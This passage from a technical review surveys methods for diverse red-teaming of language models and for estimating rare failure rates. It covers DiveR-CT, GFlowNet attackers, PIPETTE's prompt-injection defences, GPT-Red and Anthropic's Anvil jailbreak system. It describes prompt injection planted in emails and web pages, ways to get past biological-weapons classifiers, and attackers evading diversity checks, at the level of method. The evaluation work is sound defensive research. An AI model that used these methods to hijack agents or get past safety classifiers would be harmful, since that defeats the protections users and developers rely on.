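DiveR-CT instead compares each new prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. After 16 copies of a prompt, all the nearest neighbours are identical to it, and another copy earns no diversity reward. The method also sets a target for how unsafe the answers should be instead of seeking the most unsafe answers possible, which leaves the attacker freer to vary its prompts.

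The table compares DiveR-CT with an earlier method, curiosity-driven red teaming, and with reinforcement learning that rewards prompts only for eliciting unsafe answers. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the methods to have similar success rates, because it is easy to produce varied prompts if they don't have to elicit unsafe answers. Higher scores mean more diversity.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity of wording | Average embedding distance |
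|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for unsafe answers only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity-driven, lower target | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, lower target | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |

Most of the gain came from having any diversity reward at all. DiveR-CT increased the average embedding distance by only 5 to 8% over the curiosity-driven method. Its score for diversity of wording was 31% higher at the higher success rate, but only 4% higher at the lower one.

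A search can score well on the measure it optimises while doing worse on other measures of diversity. When Zhao and colleagues made DiveR-CT optimise the distance from all earlier prompts, the average embedding distance rose to 0.411, the highest in the experiment, but this variant did worse than the standard version on all three other diversity measures.

The main target was a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, although DiveR-CT's attacks on Llama 3 8B were also more varied than those of the older methods. The choice of judge also mattered, because a search can't learn to find failures that its judge doesn't detect. With a newer safety classifier as the judge, DiveR-CT found prompts related to cybersecurity that had not appeared with the original one.

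### Grids of risk and style

Two prompts can be far apart in an embedding space because they mention different people, places or products. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines variety by the harm an attack causes and the style of the attack. Its grid has 154 cells, which combine 14 categories of risk, such as violent crime and privacy, with 11 styles of attack, such as role play and technical language.

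During training, the method picks a cell and has the attacker write a prompt that belongs in it. Judge models estimate the probability that the prompt has the right category, the probability that it has the right style, and how unsafe the answer is. The reward is the product of these three numbers, so a successful attack in the wrong cell gets a low reward. The method divides the styles among four attacker models.

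Wang and colleagues score a method by keeping only the most effective prompt in each cell. A thousand attacks in one cell count no more than the best one alone, much as a DPP takes at most one of a thousand exact copies. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, which can be misleading on its own because a prompt fills a cell even if the model answers it safely. The QD-Score (for quality and diversity) is the sum of the safety judge's scores for the prompts kept. Wang and colleagues report improvements of 28% in coverage and 26% in QD-Score over earlier methods.

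A grid can only spread a search over the cells its designers included. None of the 14 risk categories covers confirming a user's delusion, so the earlier question about a router that puts thoughts into someone's head fits none of them well. The judge would have to file the failure under a loosely related category, such as bad specialist advice, or treat the answer as safe.

Evaluators can also use labels to measure the variety of the attacks a search has found. *ASPIRE* (2026) labels each successful attack on an agent by its consequence, its method and the place where the attacker inserted it. It then calculates the Gini-Simpson index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen attacks have different labels. If 90% of attacks use one method and 10% use another, the index is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18.

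This index barely changes when the search finds a rare kind of attack. A third method that accounts for one attack in 1,000 would raise it only from 18.0 to 18.2%. *ASPIRE* also reports Shannon entropy, another measure of how evenly the attacks are spread, but it also gives little weight to a category with very few attacks. Evaluators who care about rare failures should also count the categories found.

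### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach changes the goal of training. Instead of learning to produce the prompts with the highest reward, the attacker learns to produce every prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(y) = R(y) / Z

Here R(y) is the reward for prompt y, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If there were only three possible prompts, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, an attacker that maximises reward would always send the first, while one that samples in proportion to reward would send the three 50%, 44% and 6% of the time.

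Models trained this way are called generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Z is impossible to calculate for all possible texts, so earlier versions had to estimate it during training, which made them unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid it by comparing prompts in pairs. For any two prompts, Z cancels out, and their probabilities should have the same ratio as their rewards. Training minimises

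[log(P(y₁) / P(y₂)) − log(R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

The method ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because small differences may be noise from the judge. It also gives no reward to gibberish, which safety classifiers sometimes mistake for a harmful prompt.

Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker and tested them on a small Qwen model. They counted distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts that had similar text embeddings.

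| Method | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming (a grid method) | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The count of distinct attacks depends on both the number of successes and their variety. Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successes, but nearly every one counted as distinct. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950, or roughly seven per group. Jailbreak-R1 was also at a disadvantage because Kwon and colleagues used the published version without retraining it on the target.

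The grouping has the same weakness as other measures based on text, since one technique applied to several topics may count as several attacks. Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on grouping, in which they trained the target to refuse the attacks found by one method and then attacked it with another. After the target was trained on attacks from Stable-GFlowNet, only 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's attacks succeeded. In the reverse test, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded. This is better evidence than the grouping that Stable-GFlowNet had found more kinds of weakness, although a model that had simply learned to refuse more requests would also resist more attacks.

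Proportional sampling stops the attacker from settling on one prompt, but it still favours techniques that work in many wordings. Suppose one technique works in a million wordings and another in only ten, all with the same reward. A perfectly trained proportional attacker would use the second technique about once in 100,000 attempts. A DPP could give the second technique a much larger share, but only if its kernel rated the first technique's million wordings as similar to one another.

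### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Developers train models to resist the attacks they find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search that finds more attacks also leads to a better defence. It studied prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider plants in emails, web pages or other material that an agent reads while working for a user.

Two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were run on the same 560 tasks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

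The researchers trained separate copies of the model on the two collections and tested them on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that the copies had not seen in training. Two of these made repeated revisions, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The researchers reported the success rate of the most effective attack against each copy. With reinforcement learning, this rate was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

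The worst case in the table is the number of tasks, out of 40, on which an attacker hijacked the agent. In supervised training, the model learns to copy recorded examples of the right actions. The last column shows the results with the researchers' own search tool.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
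| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. That difference is about 1.9 standard errors if its two results are treated as independent, so chance could explain it. The other differences amount to only one or two tasks. The Llama comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of a larger collection, because PISmith found only 7% more attacks than RL-Hammer on that model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that simple attacks had already worked on the 40 tasks against the unprotected Qwen model. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

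He and colleagues argue that the larger collection contained many versions of a few techniques. Both tools had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in the text. PISmith encouraged less predictable word choices, and RL-Hammer could reward differences in word sequences or embeddings. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their attacker could satisfy such checks with superficial changes, such as different capitalization or irrelevant extra text, while using the same technique.

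To test this explanation, the researchers needed a measure of technique. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model explains how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. An algorithm reduces the embeddings of these explanations to a short list of components, so that each explanation is approximately a combination of a few components. One attack can therefore use several techniques.
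3. For a new attack, another language model rates how completely the closest components explain it. The researchers convert the rating to a score from 0 to 1.

If a tool keeps finding new techniques, the list of those it has found should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds. This suggests that both tools stopped finding new techniques, but the scores depend on language models to describe and grade them.

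PIPETTE multiplies the reward for success by 1 minus this score, so a successful attack earns an extra reward only to the extent that the existing list can't explain it. Its list eventually scored about 0.60 on the unfamiliar attacks. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks against Qwen3-4B (8,299) and produced the best defence in all four comparisons, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The tools also sampled their attacks differently, so a wider range of techniques may not account for the whole improvement.

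### What a DPP would spread over

None of these experiments used a DPP to choose a test suite, but their findings about wording and technique apply to a DPP's kernel. A DPP favors prompts that differ in whatever its embedding encodes. If the embedding mostly reflects topic, the DPP will pick prompts on many topics, but it can cover fewer techniques than a random choice.

Suppose a pool has four prompts, one for each combination of two topics and two techniques. With a text embedding, two prompts on the same topic might have a similarity of 0.8, two that share only a technique 0.2, and two that share neither 0. The determinant for a suite of two prompts is then 0.36 if they share a topic, 0.96 if they share a technique, and 1 if they differ in both. There are two pairs of each type, so the determinants of all six pairs add up to 4.64.

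The DPP covers both techniques if it picks a pair on the same topic or a pair that differs in both topic and technique. The probability of this is (2 × 0.36 + 2 × 1) / 4.64, or 59%. A pair chosen uniformly at random covers both techniques 67% of the time.

| How the suite is chosen | Covers both topics | Covers both techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 67% | 67% |
| DPP, similarity mostly by topic | 84% | 59% |
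| DPP, similarity mostly by technique | 59% | 84% |
| DPP, topic and technique weighted equally | 70% | 70% |

The DPP works as intended in every case, but it covers techniques less well than random selection when the kernel mostly measures topic, because discouraging repeated topics makes it more likely to pick the same technique twice. Other similarity-based selectors, including facility location, also depend on what the embedding encodes.

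Kernels based on text embeddings take the least compute, work on any prompt, and don't require running the model under test. But He and colleagues point out that details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate the similarity between two attacks, and Tava's results show that length affects it too. Two attacks can also exploit the same weakness while having almost no words in common.

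Labels for risk and technique come closer to describing how a prompt could cause a failure. A language model can assign them before anyone runs the model under test, although it will make mistakes. But a fixed list of labels limits what a DPP can do. If similarity is 1 for prompts in the same cell of Wang and colleagues' grid and 0 for all others, the kernel's rank is at most 154, so the suite cannot have more than 154 prompts. The kernel also treats prompts in the same cell as identical, even if the model fails on only one of them.

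Embedding written explanations, as PIPETTE does, avoids the fixed list and can show that one attack combines several techniques. For prompts that aren't attacks, a language model could describe what a safe answer would have to take into account, and evaluators could embed that description instead of the prompt. The router question might then lie close to other questions that contain signs of a delusion, whatever appliance they mention. However, PIPETTE's explanations describe attacks that have already worked, and it may be much harder to explain why an untested prompt could cause a failure.

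A kernel could also use model-internal features, the numbers that the model under test computes as it processes a prompt. These might reflect how that model interprets the prompt, and evaluators could record them without generating or grading an answer. But evaluators would need access to the model's internals, and the features change whenever the developer updates the model. The features may also miss the most important failures. If a model fails to detect the sign of psychosis in the router question, its features may look like those for an ordinary networking question.

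The red-teaming experiments above did not test internal features. The closest evidence comes from the image classifiers, where diversity in the features of a separate model was a much better guide to faults than coverage of the tested model's own neurons. That result may not hold for language models. Evaluators could compare kernels by repeating the earlier check for clustering with each one.

### Searches that follow the target

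Unlike a fixed suite, an adaptive search can respond to the target's answers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to search this way. The attacker looks mainly for prompt injections, but also for ways to make models give harmful answers that they would normally refuse.

GPT-Red can send a draft attack to the target, read the response, and revise the draft before submitting a final version. In a separate experiment, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often by revising its drafts like this than by making the same number of independent attempts. Revisions can exploit partial progress, which Srivastava's worst-case model would never show.

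OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. This setup encouraged variety because once the defenders learned to resist one type of attack, GPT-Red had to find another.

This did not always prevent collapse. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths led it to target each one's particular weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. This is good evidence, independent of text embeddings, that the attacks differed in ways that affected whether they worked. For the finished system, however, Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of attacks by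 reading examples and did not report a score.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt-injection challenge, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The attacker had not been trained on these scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try. Its search also starts from a goal and a place to insert the attack, so it doesn't explore every way an agent could fail.

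OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In tests that used stronger attacks or kinds of task left out of its training, it resisted between about half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. It did far better on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a chat message instead of outside material. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of these.

A failure rate of 0.05% is 1 in 2,000, so 200 attacks drawn independently from the same source would show no failure about 90% of the time. A small random suite can therefore miss the failures that remain after training, even when the prompts come from a strong attacker. A search that keeps adapting to the new model has a better chance of finding them, but it needs many more than 200 queries.

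Evaluators can add the attacks from such a search to their pool and use a DPP to choose among them. This adds prompts that no one would have collected from ordinary use, but they reflect the weaknesses of the models that the attacker faced. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Unless evaluators repeat the search for each new model, the DPP will be choosing from a pool in which fewer and fewer attacks work.

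## Estimating rare failures directly

A red-teaming search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. A random suite of 200 prompts with no failures only puts an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate. Several newer methods can estimate rates of 1 in 10,000 or lower, often from about a thousand tests. But evaluators usually have to decide in advance which failure they are looking for, and most of the methods need access to the model's internals or its next-word probabilities.

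### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q under which failures are more common than under the real distribution P. To correct for this, it weights each failure x by P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the tilt raises it to 1 in 2 by making every failure 5,000 times as likely. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000. In 200 draws, evaluators see about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × (1/5,000) / 200, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 7% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about two million draws to be equally precise.

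A bad tilt can make the estimate far too low while the standard error still looks small. Suppose the failures take two forms, with rates of 1 in 100,000 and 9 in 100,000, and the tilt raises the first to 1 in 2 but lowers the second to 1 in a million. Each failure of the first form then has a weight of 1/50,000. A sample of 200 prompts would contain about 100 of these failures and almost certainly none of the second form, so the estimate would be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 7%.

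The second form appears in 0.02% of samples of this size. When it does, its weight of 90 raises the estimate to 45%, which is 4,500 times the true rate. The average estimate over infinitely many samples equals the true rate, but the estimate from any single sample is far from it.

Evaluators can partly protect themselves by taking half the draws from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so one draw can add at most 1 percentage point to the estimate. But the second form still appears in only 0.9% of samples, and the rest give an estimate about ten times too low.

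### Rare prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on the inputs to three small models. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model producing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output.

To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would usually produce no examples at all.

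They built the tilted distribution in two ways. The first used gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output, to make useful tokens more likely at each position separately. The second used a random walk through complete inputs, so it could find tokens that mattered only in combination. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

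Both versions have to find inputs that cause the event, which makes them a form of red teaming. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that don't need to find any. The main method records the model's internal activations on n random inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token, so 65,536 real activations yield more than four billion artificial ones. This method beat direct sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling.

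*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, which can bias the result. For example, the first part might be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second might be 1 when the first is 0, and 0 otherwise. These parts are uncorrelated, but a failure that requires both to equal 1 never happens. Combining them as if they were independent would give a failure rate of 1 in 9.

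Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because some failures are almost impossible to find by search. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output of the hash function SHA-256, but it is easy to calculate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random. The same reasoning might help with the hash-based triggers that defeat every prompt selector, if evaluators could recognise the hash inside the model. But the experiments cover only small models, single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent of one another.

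### Rare answers to one prompt

Much of the later work estimates how often a model's varying answers to a fixed prompt are unsafe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without any special attack. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions had at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

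To avoid drawing so many answers, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and reweighted them. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Estimates of lower probabilities are less certain because the researchers checked them against only 10,000 direct samples.

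They also found that rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated Phi-4's probability at about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings, about 200,000 times as high. This is a serious problem for diverse selection because the two wordings mean nearly the same thing, so an embedding would probably place them close together and a DPP would seldom choose both. A suite could include the question and still miss the wording on which the model often fails.

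Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that safety training has made rare. In their main example, they trained a model to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures either before or after this training, so evaluators could not tell whether it had helped.

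Their method measures how training changed the probability of each next token, then reverses that change and continues in the same direction past the original model until failures are common. In one batch, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. Evaluators can then estimate the trained model's failure rate by reweighting these failures or by extrapolating back to the trained model, which assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. The method estimates the line's slope from the failures in the same batch.

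The extrapolated failure rate is sensitive to the slope. This batch came from 5.5 steps beyond the trained model, where one step is the size of the original change. If the natural logarithm of the rate fell by 1.7 per step back toward the trained model, that model would fail about once in 95,000 answers. If it fell by 1.5 per step, the model would fail about once in 32,000.

Across 41 tests, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. Reweighting was more accurate for short pieces of code with a single form of failure. For longer code, whose failures took several forms, reweighting was sometimes far off and extrapolation did better. This is the problem from the bad tilt example, occurring in a real model.

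Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event while limiting how far it departs from the original. They check for unstable weights by calculating the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. This check can't detect that a form of failure is missing from the sample. In the example of a bad tilt, the effective sample size would almost always look as reassuring as with a good tilt.

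For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. The researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could establish, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and tested only GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. The results are good evidence that the calculation works for extremely rare events, but they don't yet show that it works for dangerous behaviour in a frontier model.

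| Study | What varies | Rarest events tested | Tests per estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | 1 in a billion | 65,536 | Better than direct sampling |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | About 1 in 10,000 | 500 to 1,000 | Similar to direct sampling with 10 to 20 times as many answers |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Answers | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
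| Yang and colleagues | Answers | 1 in a billion | 128, after training | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16, on average (GPT-2, events rarer than 1 in 10 million) |

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than a tilted one. They regularly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem, based on the model's internal activations, more likely to end in the rare event.

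A diverse suite instead gives evaluators one or a few answers to each of many prompts, including kinds of prompt they might not have thought to study. That is too few answers per prompt to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The methods for rare answers can measure such a rate, but they don't choose the prompts. If nobody thinks to ask about a router that puts thoughts into someone's head, a precise failure rate for a question about bombs won't reveal the model's failures on the router question.

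Evaluators could combine the two methods by choosing 200 prompts with a DPP and estimating the failure rate on each. At 1,000 answers per prompt, this would take 200,000 answers, which may be affordable for short conversations. Agent tasks can cost much more. Each run in the long terminal benchmark described earlier costs $48, so 1,000 runs of a single task would cost $48,000.

### Varied answers instead of varied prompts

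Diversity can also help evaluators find unsafe answers to a prompt they have already chosen. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that refusals tend to resemble one another, while unsafe answers usually lie elsewhere in the embedding space. A varied set of answers is therefore likely to include some that aren't refusals.

Their method starts 1,024 answers to the same prompt and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256 of these beginnings, extends them by another 64 tokens, keeps 64 of them, and completes those. At each stage, it favours beginnings to which the model assigns high probability and that are far apart on average. For answers of 512 tokens, the method generates about 106,000 tokens instead of the 524,000 needed to complete all 1,024 answers.

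The researchers tested four models on four sets of harmful prompts and counted a success when at least one answer was unsafe. In all 16 combinations, the 64 selected answers had at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 complete random answers. On the two models they timed, the method took 8 to 29% as long. Its average success rate was 96%, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary random answers.

Many of these failures were not very rare. On one model, 16 ordinary answers included an unsafe one for 49 to 82% of the prompts, depending on the prompt set. The method did less well on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, where unsafe answers were harder to find. It succeeded on 43% of prompts there, compared with 56% for 1,024 random answers and 15% for 64.

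The selection rule also differs from a DPP, because average distance can be high even in a set with many exact copies. More importantly, the method diversifies responses rather than prompts, so it provides no evidence that a diverse set of prompts would reach rare failures. It also doesn't estimate a failure rate, because it over-represents unusual answers by design.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a sample

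Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it would show the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether the prompt produced a failure. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost never produce a failure in a single test, but that probability still provides information about how bad the worst prompts might be.

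For each prompt with elicitation probability p, they calculated a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Their method assumes that, among the highest scores, the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds then satisfies

log(1/n) = aψ + b

They estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample and extended the line to larger n. They chose this form because statistical theory shows that the maximum of a large sample often follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives such a line. But other tails are possible, and a sample of a few hundred prompts may be too small to show which tail is correct.

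The equation implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. As a simplified example, suppose p is 1 in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
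| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are sampled.

In their main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and reported an overall range of up to three orders of magnitude. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by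 more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The new method also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the simpler method. But most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but excludes the many other ways to give the same information. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer with a key term, such as an essential ingredient, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to replace the fixed sentence with the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%.

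A forecast can still miss a separate kind of failure if the sample contains no examples of it. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger that always makes the model fail, while the risk on all other prompts follows the straight line. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no trigger, and a forecast based on its ten highest scores would then miss these failures. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study users who adapt their prompts to the model.

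The need for a shared distribution also rules out using a DPP suite in the ordinary way. The suite overrepresents unusual prompts, so its worst 1% isn't necessarily like the worst 1% of real prompts, and a forecast based on it would attach the wrong frequencies to the scores.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Evaluators can also estimate the chance that the next test will show a kind of failure they haven't seen before. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

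Suppose 1,000 random tests produce 40 failures of 20 different kinds, and 12 of those kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because, if we set aside each test in turn, exactly 12 show a kind of failure that is absent from the other 999.

The estimate depends on how evaluators group the failures. Treating all 40 as different kinds would raise it to 4%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number of kinds seen once, and so overstates how many remain undiscovered.

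A suite with no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which is false reassurance. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to avoid this by classifying all behaviour, not just failures. If 200 tests show no failure but 30 kinds of behaviour appear only once, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 15%. Any failure would be new, so 15% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance of a failure. This limit is very loose because most new behaviour may be harmless.

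The estimate can also be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general error bound that is 16 percentage points for 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, far more than the estimate of 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a tighter limit that remains valid even if evaluators check it after every test and stop when they like the result.

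Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A suite of 200 is far too small for this, and 10% is a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000. They add that their limit does not account for severity, so a kind of failure not yet seen could be catastrophic.

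### Why Good–Turing fails on a DPP sample

The Good–Turing estimate relies on repeats. In independent random draws, many repeats and few kinds seen once suggest that evaluators have found most of what is there. A DPP avoids repeats by design, so evaluators can infer little from their absence about what remains to be found.

Suppose a pool contains ten unrelated prompts, with 1,000 exact copies of each, and the model fails on each of the ten in a different way. A k-DPP that selects ten prompts always takes one of each, so every kind of failure appears once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw shows a new kind of failure is then 100%, even though all ten kinds have already been seen. With ten independent random draws, the estimate would average 39%, close to the true chance of 35%.

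The Good–Turing estimate can also be too low. Suppose the pool contains 9,990 prompts that lie at a single point in the embedding space but each cause a different kind of failure, plus 1,000 unrelated prompts that the model answers safely. A k-DPP suite of 200 almost always contains one prompt from the large group and never more. The estimate is then 1/200, or 0.5%, although a random prompt from the pool has a 91% chance of showing a new failure.

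Adaptive searches bias the estimate too, because what they are likely to find changes as they run. *STADS* (2018), which applies Good–Turing estimation to automated software testing, found that this bias was large at the start of a search and shrank as discoveries became less frequent.

Li and colleagues' method can correct for a biased or changing choice of tests, but only if evaluators know how much more or less likely each prompt is than in real use, and only if that ratio is bounded. A DPP breaks the second condition because it can't draw an exact copy of a prompt it has already drawn, and no finite weight can make up for a prompt that can't appear. Evaluators who want a Good–Turing estimate as well as a diverse suite should therefore draw some prompts independently at random and calculate the estimate from those alone.

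## What bug bounties and live use show that suites miss

Outsiders often find failures that a developer's own tests missed. To judge diverse selection, we need to know whether the prompts that caused these failures were outside the pool, in a crowded part of it, or in a sparse part, where a k-DPP might have picked one.

### Bounty hunters and an automated attacker

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate systems that block dangerous requests and answers. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined (*Previous goals*, 2026).

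Anthropic announced in October that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submissions to bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. The bounties ran between April 20 and September 11 and used eight questions and three generations of classifier. For each of the 24 combinations, Anthropic compared the best human submission with the system's best result. The system won 23 comparisons and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

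The system, called Anvil, runs many Claude sessions in parallel, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's technical post. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing it in another language. Each session then revises its messages based on the target's answers, so a pool of prompts collected in advance would not contain these conversations. In related tests on hacking tasks, over 84% of sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find the classifier's limits. The hardest tasks took about 2,800 messages each.

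Anvil's record may partly reflect weak competition. In one bounty, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. If the other bounties went similarly, Anvil often competed against few successful jailbreaks.

The best result for each question also gives little information about the range of attacks, so Anthropic sampled attack records from both sides and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies.

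| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score on 21 |
| Only people | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Only Anvil | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

Of the 54 strategies, people used 48 and Anvil used 36. Anvil missed more than a third of the strategies people used. The missed strategies tended to be weaker, but a developer who tested only with Anvil might never see them. A DPP based on strategy labels could have spread a test suite across all 54, but only after someone had discovered them.

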